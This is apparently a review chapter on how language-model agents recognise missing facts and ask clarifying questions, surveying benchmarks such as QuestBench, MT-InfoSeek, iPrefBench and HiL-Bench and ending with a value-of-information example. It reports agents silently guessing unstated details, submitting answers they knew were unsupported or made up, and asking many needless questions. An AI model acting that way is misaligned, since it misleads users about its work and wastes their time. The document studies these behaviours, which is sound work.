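Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, ask how the theory applies to people who use chatbots. Their paper is a thought experiment whose hypotheses they have not yet tested. A web searcher sees a page of links and knows roughly what else is available. A chatbot gives one answer in one growing conversation, so the user can't see the alternatives or estimate what is lost by accepting it. The same question may also get a different answer next time. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that chatbot users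 rely on trust, based on reputation and past experience, where web users would rely on scent.

Some agents are in the same position as these users because their search tool returns a written summary instead of a list of results, which leaves them no links to judge and no patch to leave. Counting such an agent's sources measures the search tool at least as much as the agent. Evaluators who want to measure an agent's own choices need to give it a tool that shows the results it can choose from.

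Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that generative AI changes the balance of effort that foraging theory assumes. They compare this to the change from gathering food to farming it, because people who used to spend their effort moving between sources now increasingly spend it prompting a model and correcting its output. This may describe how people write summaries, but a model asked for the discount in the renewal offer could only invent a figure unless it found the offer first.

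The theory also gives little guidance on when to stop searching altogether. Charnov's rule is for a forager who always has another patch to go to, but most tasks end once the agent has what it needs. In West and Dragut's law school task, for example, one official directory lists nearly all the schools. Two commercial research agents that could use such a list found over 90% of them, more than any of the PatchScout rules did. After an agent has found a page like that, its rate of gain drops to almost nothing everywhere, and it should stop.

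Researchers have begun to treat when to stop searching as a separate decision. *CaRT* (2025) describes an agent that chooses at each step whether to seek more information or give its final answer, for instance when making a medical diagnosis. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) builds foraging theory into an agent's training. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026), a control program instructs the agent to stop searching when the usefulness of its results has stayed below a threshold for several searches in a row.

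That last rule saves tokens when the missing fact cannot be found or the agent already has it. It could fail badly in the renewal task, where an analyst who searches the folder, the client's file and old e-mails for a discount will find nothing three times in a row and should then call the account manager.

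## Recognising what is missing

An agent can look for a missing fact only after it notices that the fact is missing. For example, an analyst who doesn't suspect that a discount applies will write an offer of €50 and see nothing wrong. The record of the episode will contain no failed search, so it will look like the record of a task that needed no search.

Noticing that information is missing, judging how much is missing and naming it are separate skills, and a model can have one without the others. Researchers have measured these skills mostly with puzzles, because a program can check exactly which values a puzzle lacks.

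### Puzzles with one missing value

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) collects problems that a model could solve if it knew one more value. Each is a *constraint satisfaction problem*, with variables, rules that connect them, known values for some of them, and a target variable to work out. The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values don't determine the target. The model sees a list of possible questions, along with the option "No questions needed", and has to choose one whose answer would determine the target.

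The renewal offer can take this form. Suppose the statement contains two rules:

offer = list price × (1 − discount)

licences in use = 200 − spare licences

A task gives a list price of €50 and asks for the offer price, but it gives neither the discount nor the number of spare licences. Only the discount affects the offer price, which is €44 at a 12% discount and €45 at a 10% discount, however many licences are spare.

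A solver can find the right question by working backward from the target. The offer depends on the list price, which is known, and on the discount, which isn't, so the solver should ask for the discount. It needn't ask about the spare licences, which don't affect the offer. A slower method is to take each unknown in turn, suppose its value is known, and check whether the target follows. An irrelevant unknown like the spare licences is a useful control, because an agent that asks about it is probably asking about everything. The arithmetic problems in QuestBench contain such unknowns, because the researchers removed irrelevant values along with the one that matters.

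Models did well on the arithmetic, where the top scores were 99% on equations and 94% on word problems, but none reached 50% on the logic problems or the block problems. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether some other description fits her. The block problems involve moving stacked blocks when the position of one block is uncertain. A simple program that searched at most ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the block problems.

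Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The relationship between the skills is more likely to still hold. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem but chose the right question for only 37.4% of them. The first result somewhat overstates its solving ability, because the answers were true or false and a problem could have several completed versions, so one lucky guess was enough.

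Li and colleagues also mixed complete problems with incomplete ones and told the models to answer "not sure" when a value was missing. Of the block problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered "not sure" to only 1.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6% and GPT-4o to 0.7%. Noticing that a problem was incomplete was only weakly related to naming the missing value, with rank correlations of 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for blocks and a little under 0.3 for arithmetic.

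### Puzzles with several missing values

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to problems that lack several values at once. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They measure the size of a gap as the smallest number of values guaranteed to determine the target.

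Suppose the target is an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers will always identify it, but knowing any two of these may not, so the gap has size three. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough to identify it, but the solver cannot know that beforehand.

The researchers tested models at three levels. A model first estimates how many values are missing, then picks a smallest set of values that would be enough, and finally asks for values one at a time until it decides to answer.

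In the logic problems, models almost always detected that something was missing, labelling only 0.6% of the incomplete problems as complete. They were much worse at judging how many values were missing. Averaged over 17 model versions, they gave the right number for 81% of problems with one missing value, 42% with two and 24% with three. With two missing values, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high, although the answer options were balanced around two.

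The 0.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the scored problems had a gap and the prompt asked directly whether the facts were sufficient. A model that always reported a gap would have done just as well. A fair test of whether models notice gaps also needs complete problems, as in QuestBench.

Picking the right set was harder than counting. Even when told how many values were missing, models often chose the wrong ones. Most of the logic problems have several smallest sets, so the researchers designated one and barred the model from asking for the alternatives. GPT-5 shows how little these two skills can matter once a model is free to ask:

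| GPT-5 on logic problems | One value missing | Three values missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right number of missing values | 93.5% | 25.5% |
| Picked exactly the right set, without knowing its size | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Obtained enough values by asking one at a time | 100% | 95.5% |

The last row, *final sufficiency*, records whether the values a model obtained are enough to determine the target, regardless of the answer it gives. Because the answers are true or false, a model can guess correctly without enough information. With three values missing, Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.5% of problems correctly but had enough information in only 40.5%.

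GPT-5 could reassess what was missing after every reply, so its poor initial estimate did little harm. It also asked more questions than it needed to. When three values were missing, it asked an average of 4.7 questions, and in 81.5% of those problems it kept asking after it had enough information. MT-InfoSeek doesn't penalize extra questions, but an account manager who received them might mind.

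Stopping early hurt weaker models more. Qwen3-30B obtained enough values in 27.5% of the problems with three missing values. When the researchers rejected any answer given before the third question, the figure rose to 53.2%, although the model still chose what to ask. The same rule made no reliable difference to GPT-5-mini, which had reached 85.8% without it.

### Everyday requests

Unlike a puzzle, a request for a restaurant booking doesn't state its rules or name its target, and the agent could work out many of the missing details alone. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The phone belongs to an invented person with 3,051 past events, such as bookings, payments and messages, and the agent can read them all.

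A detail missing from a request is either *inferable* from the history or *ask-only*, meaning the agent can get it only by asking a simulated respondent, a language model that plays the phone's owner. If the owner writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations but has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven agents. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that could be learned only by asking, while the other agents asked for between 11% and 26%. Between 60% and 77% of each agent's questions obtained a new detail of this kind, and the rest were repeated, irrelevant, or about something already in the history.

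Ning and colleagues read failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B to see why the agents didn't ask for missing details. In a *silent guess*, the agent noticed that a detail was open and chose a value itself. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking but decided against it. In a *silent default*, the agent never treated the detail as a decision. For example, one agent had to book a round trip without being told the dates, and it kept the dates the app had already filled in. Only the silent default is a failure to recognize a gap, but both produce the same wrong booking, so an evaluator needs the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

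A long history seems to make it harder for agents to notice what is missing. As the researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B more of the history, the model got more of the details it could infer right, but the share it asked for of the details it could learn only by asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. By contrast, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when they found that the owner's preferred option was unavailable, a gap that appears only after work has begun.

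An agent that asks nothing can still show that it noticed a gap. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models do 86 everyday tasks three times each and used a language model to label every run on 23 habits. One habit is how the agent responds to missing information. Its five labels include asking and waiting for a reply, filling the gap with a stated assumption, filling it silently, and leaving the affected content out.

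The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled gaps without mentioning it. If an agent doesn't mention that its travel plan assumes the user has a car, a user without one might book a hotel based on that plan. Stating the assumption shows that the agent noticed the gap and lets the user correct it, so a test that counts only clarifying questions will underrate agents that state their assumptions instead of asking.

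Song and colleagues did not measure whether the assumptions were good. They found that models' descriptions of their own habits matched their behavior on only about half of the 23, so asking a model whether it flags missing information cannot replace observing what it does.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that users leave out because of who they are. They took 74 web tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model play 44 invented people, who each put their tasks in their own words. The share of requirements that nine models met fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the reworded requests.

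The simulated user had the full instructions and would answer questions about them, but the agents rarely asked. In information tasks with requirements left out, two of the nine models asked a question in 23.0% and 11.8% of runs, and the other seven did so in 5% or fewer. Across the whole experiment, the agents asked 609 questions, 24% of them about an omitted requirement.

Requiring the agent to ask a question did not obviously help. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting on a reworded request, it met 42.1% of requirements, against 43.4% without the rule. With the complete original instructions, the rule lowered its score on action tasks from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated person replied with new constraints that the scoring didn't include.

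The effect was small partly because missing information caused only a minority of the failures. Of the runs that scored lower than those given the original instructions, 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said but still got something wrong. Some unmentioned requirements are also things no sensible agent would ask about, such as leaving a particular page open in the browser.

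### Whether puzzles predict behavior in messy tasks

Puzzle scores don't transfer well even from one kind of puzzle to another. In MT-InfoSeek's logic problems with three values missing, GPT-5 obtained enough information in 95.5% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38.0%. The ranking reversed on problems about whether a particular gene ends up active, also with three values missing, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95.5% and GPT-5 60.0%.

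Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the only model that was tested on both MT-InfoSeek and iPrefBench. On iPrefBench, it asked for 23.9% of the ask-only details. One model is too few to tell whether puzzle scores predict everyday behavior. Answering that would require testing the same dozen or so models on both benchmarks.

Results on puzzles are probably only weakly linked to performance on practical work, because most puzzles supply every rule, whereas an analyst has to know already that account managers promise discounts. The medical problems in MT-InfoSeek are an exception, since the model normally has to supply the medical knowledge itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a patient has pain in an upper limb, and the questions that lead to a diagnosis of trigger finger depend on knowing which conditions affect the hand. With three findings withheld, GPT-5-mini reached the right conclusion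 in 55.7% of cases, and in 88.4% when the researchers gave it the textbook's decision trees. Much of its trouble in finding what was missing therefore came from a lack of medical knowledge, which a logic puzzle would not have revealed.

Puzzles also prompt the model to look for missing information. The prompt for the question-by-question stage of MT-InfoSeek included a warning that the initial facts were insufficient. Removing the warning made no measurable difference to GPT-5-mini, but it lowered one small Qwen model's final sufficiency on the logic problems by 14 percentage points.

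Ning and colleagues tried something similar on everyday tasks. Before starting work, the agent had to identify whatever the history could not resolve and ask about it. With this added phase, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85.0% of the ask-only details instead of 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. So it could find most of the gaps when told to look. But it also asked more needless questions, as the share that obtained a new ask-only detail fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

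Most benchmarks could easily run everyday tasks both with and without such a phase. An agent that improves with the phase as much as Claude Sonnet 5 did can recognize gaps but doesn't look for them unprompted, and a better instruction may fix that. An agent that doesn't improve probably lacks the knowledge to see what is missing, and telling it to ask more would mostly waste the user's time.

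## Asking or guessing when facts have been removed

Most tests of whether agents ask for missing facts start from a task that models can already solve. The designer removes some facts, gives them to a simulated respondent, and adds a tool the agent can use to ask it questions. This takes much less work than writing new tasks, because the original files and scoring program can be reused.

Removing facts from a task works only if agents can't pass without them. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use a web browser while receiving first-person images, includes requests that could refer to more than one item on a website. Reviewers examined 78 runs, from four models, in which the agent ended up with the right item. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. Only three runs included an answer that told the agent which item was meant. A score based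 on the final result would count all 78 runs as successes.

### Ambig-SWE, the forerunner

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each problem report as a short summary without the details needed for a fix. Agents worked from the complete report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated respondent who had the complete report. With the respondent's help, agents solved up to 74% more problems than with the summary alone. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its success rate on complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

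In that experiment, the prompt told agents that the user was holding back details and that they should ask for them. To see whether agents would ask without being told that details were missing, the researchers gave them either a complete report or a summary at random and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. An agent was right if it asked about a summary or didn't ask about a complete report. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time with the mildest encouragement and 89% with the strongest. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it scored 50%. With the strongest encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 94% of the summaries but also about 93% of the complete reports.

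Some agents could solve a problem from its summary. Qwen 3 Coder fixed one by recalling internet standards for writing dates, and the researchers suspect that some models had seen the problems in training. The summaries were also vaguer than real incomplete reports, which contain more code and error messages. An agent could see from the summary that details were missing, so it could ask all its questions before opening a file.

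### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tried to rule out both lucky passes and early questions. Half of their 300 tasks are coding problems from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions that a model answers by writing a query in SQL, a database language. The researchers picked tasks on which top models had a pass@3 of about 85% with full information. Annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total:

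| Type of gap | Share | Example from a database task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time limit for "quick" |
| Ambiguous | 36% | Select countries in "the Middle East", which users define differently |
| Contradictory | 22% | Report on schools in northern California, followed by names of schools in the south |

Each gap had to meet seven criteria, and the researchers rejected it if it failed one:

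- *Realism*: it could arise in ordinary engineering or data work.
- *Criticality*: a solution that ignores it is wrong or unusable, and minor polishing would not fix it.
- *Objectivity*: it has one exact answer.
- *Vast search space*: an agent can't guess the answer or find it by trying the possibilities. This excludes common defaults such as three retries.
- *Independence*: the answer to one gap doesn't reveal another.
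- *No contamination*: the answer appears nowhere in the files, tests or database.
- *Not contrived*: it grows out of the existing task.

The builders also flattened the code's revision history so that agents couldn't look up the answers there. They rejected database tasks whose correct result was empty, because many wrong queries also return nothing.

Each task then had to pass two checks. Reference models had to solve it no more than 5% of the time without the asking tool, and at least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given every answer. The first check guards against lucky successes like those in EgoUseBench, and the second against tasks that the editing broke. Like LHAW's labels, both checks depend on which models the researchers used, so testers should repeat the first one as models improve.

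### Gaps that appear during the work

Many of the gaps can't be seen from the task statement. One task asks for schools' overall rating, but the database has seven columns with similar labels. The agent has to explore the database to notice the problem, ask about it, and then continue.

To confirm that agents had to explore, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the asking tool but no access to the database or business notes. The model found 11% of the gaps, versus 61% with full access. Its recall fell least for contradictions, which an agent can often spot by reading the request closely. The experiment covered only one model and the database half of the benchmark, but the drop is large enough to show that an agent would find few gaps by asking a standard list of opening questions.

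### Scoring the questions

When an agent asks a question, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares it with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns the words "irrelevant question". *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

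Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%. An agent that asked only one question, and a good one, would also fail the task, but its precision of 100% and recall of 20% would give it an Ask-F1 of 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50.

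The formula counts a question about a gap as relevant even if the agent has already received the answer, so rewording a good question can raise precision. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a stricter measure that credits a question only if it matches a gap no earlier question has covered. Its test set includes 80 complete coding tasks and 419 incomplete ones, and questions asked on the complete tasks lower precision. HiL-Bench calculates Ask-F1 only on tasks with gaps, so the score can't show whether an agent would ask questions when a task is complete.

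The tool also makes mistakes. In a comparison with human judgments, it recognized 91% of the valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps would have at least one rejected in about 31% of runs. The agent could rephrase the rejected question, but if it believed the reply, it would move on and fail the task.

### The first results

Trinh and colleagues tested four models in SWE-agent, a research harness. The pass rates are pass@3:

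| Model | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed with asking tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
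| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Pass rates fell much further than recall because an agent fails a task if it leaves even one gap unresolved. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps independently, it would find all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time. Its actual pass rate on the database tasks was 39.3%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that found 80% of the gaps would pass 79% of tasks, so a moderate improvement in asking can more than double the pass rate.

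The GPT models rarely asked questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, but these tasks have about four independent gaps each, so it could not have passed most of them however good its question was. Agents found fewer gaps in the coding tasks, probably because general programming habits gave them a plausible answer.

Ask-F1 did not reliably predict which model would pass. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate, although it passed only about six more of the 150 tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

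Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. They highlight that Claude recognized it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up. That figure comes from nine of 20 failures on the database tasks, all in runs without the asking tool, where a stuck agent can't do much else. With the tool, the figure was eight of 20, which is more relevant but still a very small sample. The evidence about the GPT models is stronger. They had nearly 100 reasoning failures on the database tasks both with and without the asking tool, and wrong beliefs caused at least three-quarters of them each time.

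### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward, on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 unseen tasks. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. The share of gaps the model had found was added at the end. An agent that found three of four gaps with five questions would receive 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45.

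Elfeki and colleagues report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks. Pass rates also rose, even though the reward didn't depend on solving the task. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, but the gains were smaller. This suggests that the model learned something more general than which database terms to ask about.

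The reward favors agents that ask many questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.55 and an irrelevant question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap exceeds about 15%. A colleague who had to answer these questions would probably want a higher threshold. Every training task also had gaps, so training gave the model no reason to carry out a complete request without asking questions.

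### Other harnesses and newer models

How readily an agent asks questions depends heavily on its harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products with their default settings. GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 29% in SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3% in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 27% in SWE-agent. Some of the products let an agent ask questions while it plans but discourage or prevent this once it starts writing code, which is when many of the benchmark's gaps appear.

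The researchers then added a custom asking tool and rewrote the instructions. Telling Codex that it must ask, and would fail otherwise, raised its pass rate to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised Claude Code's pass rate to only 12%, and the best set-up tried for it reached 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against relying on answers that the code only implied. Some instructions that helped one product made another worse, so a low score on a test like this may reflect a poor instruction.

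Newer models do far better. In December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed these scores, which appear to be pass@3 over all 300 tasks:

| Model, all in SWE-agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

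Each score has a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The top models now pass about as many tasks with facts removed as the early 2026 models did with every fact supplied.

The paper's conclusion that no frontier model comes close to its full-information performance is therefore probably out of date. The leaderboard covers only runs with the asking tool, so it doesn't show how large the remaining gap is or whether the new models can pass without asking. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the newer models may also have trained on them.

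### Removing facts automatically

Human annotators planted HiL-Bench's gaps by hand. LHAW, the method that Pu and colleagues devised, has a language model do it. The model first splits a task statement into short pieces, such as a file name or a rule. It rates each one for criticality (how much damage a wrong value would do) and guessability, using 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority for removal is

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

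If the renewal request had stated the 12% discount, that fact would have a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of the price list would have a priority of 0.5, because an agent could find the file by looking in the folder. The model then removes one or two high-priority pieces of information.

These ratings are only guesses. One office task asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance data and salary rates. The damaged version leaves out the calculation but still asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column. The model predicted that the agent would ask what to calculate, although the column title makes that nearly clear. Trial runs are therefore used to determine whether a removed fact matters and to sort the damaged tasks into outcome-critical, divergent and benign.

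The final 285 tasks include 70 benign ones on purpose, whereas HiL-Bench rejects any gap that agents can fill themselves. LHAW can therefore show whether agents ask when they don't need to. Averaged over the models tested, the pass@3 results were:

| Original tasks | Complete | Facts removed | Facts removed, user available | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
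| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

On the software-tool tasks, nearly all of the recovery from asking came on tasks with outcome-critical gaps. When it could ask, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% on those tasks, but only from 73% to 77% on divergent tasks. On the 20 benign tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, a difference of two tasks that may be due to chance.

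Pu and colleagues also measure *gain per question*, the improvement in the score divided by the number of questions asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the software-tool tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run and gained 0.07 points per question, against 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. These results cover 300 runs, with the gain measured in partial credit for completed steps:

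| What the agent heard about the user | Questions asked | Gain in points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |

The agent adjusted sensibly, but gain per question is an average and overstates the benefit of an additional question. Between the first row and the last, the agent asked 142 more questions and gained 8.9 more points, or 0.06 per extra question. The measure also favors agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the best gain per question on the office tasks, 0.24, but gained only 4.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1.

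### When the answer arrives

An agent that asks the right question can still ask it too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 of LHAW's damaged tasks. They took away the asking tool and had the harness deliver the missing fact at a set point, as a message from the user. They set the points as percentages of the number of actions the same model needed for the complete task. These are pass@3 rates on the software-tool tasks:

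| Missing fact | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, such as which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

Learning the goal 30% of the way through a task helped agents much less than learning it at 10%, and learning it at 70% didn't help at all. Facts about inputs lost their value more slowly, probably because agents found some of them by exploring.

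According to the abstract, any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The coding tasks contradict this, because agents that learned a missing rule 90% of the way through still passed 68%, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. Some of these rates rest on very few tasks, so small differences mean little.

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average first doing so 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came too late when the missing information concerned the goal. But an agent can't ask about seven similar columns until it has opened the database, so a fair test would measure the delay from when the gap became visible in the record, not from the start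 of the session.

### Where a stated assumption would do

HiL-Bench's criteria exclude every gap that a sensible assumption could fill, so the agent has to ask. In ordinary work, it is often enough to state an assumption. An analyst who can't reach the account manager could send their own manager a draft that says "this assumes no discount, so please correct it if we promised one". If the manager reads the note before the offer goes out, correcting a wrong assumption takes a minute. An agent that did this in HiL-Bench would fail, just like one that guessed silently, because a program checks only the final value.

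Trinh and colleagues answer that assuming doesn't work on their tasks. They reject a gap if an experienced developer could guess the answer, or if a solution that ignored it would need only minor polish. In their view, an agent that succeeds without asking got lucky, and its success is fragile. This defends HiL-Bench well as a test of whether agents ask when they have no alternative. But agents also have to recognize when they don't need to ask, and HiL-Bench hardly tests that.

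Tuning an agent to the benchmark could make it worse at ordinary work. Under the rule that helped Claude Code in HiL-Dynamics, answers implied by the code weren't good enough. That rule is safe in HiL-Bench, where the files never contain the answer. In the renewal task, it might lead an agent to ask a colleague for a price that several past invoices already show.

*π-BENCH* (2026) uses the opposite design. Its 100 tasks involve five invented users whose requests leave some needs unstated. An agent gets equal credit for meeting such a need without being told and for asking about it. GPT-5.4 (67.0%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (65.5%) nearly tied, although Claude passed more than twice as many HiL-Bench tasks as GPT-5.4. The difference in scoring may explain this, but the tasks also differ. A drawback of equal credit is that a lucky guess counts as much as an inference from the user's earlier requests.

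Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight. This is reasonable within HiL-Bench, where any unresolved gap makes the agent fail the task. In other settings, a wrong color code and a wrong discount can have very different consequences, but an agent that asks about two of four gaps has a recall of 50% whichever two it picks. A more useful score would weight each gap by how much harm a wrong guess would do.

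The score also counts questions rather than interruptions. The tool matches each question to at most one gap, even if the question covers several, so four separate messages score better than one message with four questions. An account manager would probably prefer the single message.

A more basic objection is that people don't write incomplete requests by deleting facts from complete ones. *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineers, argues that Ambig-SWE's method of cutting down a full specification doesn't directly measure how much clarifying a practitioner's own first request helps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered using real incomplete reports but had no verified complete versions to compare them with. A test designer could get both versions by saving a practitioner's first request and then interviewing them until nothing important was missing.

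## Working out which missing facts are worth asking about

Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight, but decision theory has a way to measure how much each one matters. The *value of information* is how much better a decision becomes, on average, if the decider learns a fact first. The engineer Ronald Howard explained it in 1966 using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. The most the company should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid is its expected profit with that number minus its expected profit without it.

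### A worked case

Suppose an agent has to send a parcel, and the request doesn't mention a deadline. In the past, one in five such requests turned out to have a deadline. The slow route costs €100, or €300 if there is a deadline, because the company then pays a penalty for late delivery. The fast route always costs €130.

Suppose an agent must choose between a fast route that costs €130 and a cheap one that costs €100, or €300 if there is a deadline, and the chance of a deadline is 20%. If the agent doesn't ask about the deadline, it should take the fast route, because the cheap one costs 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = €140 on average. If it asks, it can take the cheap route when there is no deadline and the fast one when there is, which costs 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 130 = €106 on average. The answer is therefore worth 130 − 106 = €24, and the agent should ask if the interruption costs less than that.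 If the person who answers is wrong one time in ten, the answer is worth only about €18.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the general rule like this:

VoI(q) = Σᵧ p(y) V(bᵧ) − V(b)

Here b stands for the agent's current beliefs, V(b) for the expected result of its best action under those beliefs, y for a possible answer to question q, and bᵧ for the agent's beliefs after hearing y. The agent subtracts the penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest remainder, and acts once no remainder is positive.

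The value of an answer isn't the same as the amount of uncertainty it removes. Here is the parcel example with different chances of a deadline. The last column gives the *information gain*, the uncertainty that the answer removes, measured in bits:

| Chance of a deadline | Best route without asking | Value of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cheap | €1.70 | 0.08 |
| 5% | Cheap | €8.50 | 0.29 |
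| 15% | Either | €25.50 | 0.61 |
| 20% | Fast | €24.00 | 0.72 |
| 50% | Fast | €15.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Fast | €3.00 | 0.47 |

Learning whether there is a deadline removes the most uncertainty when the chance of one is 50%, but the answer is worth the most when the chance is 15%, where the agent has no reason to prefer either route. If the fast route cost €90, the answer would be worth nothing at any probability, because the agent would take that route anyway.

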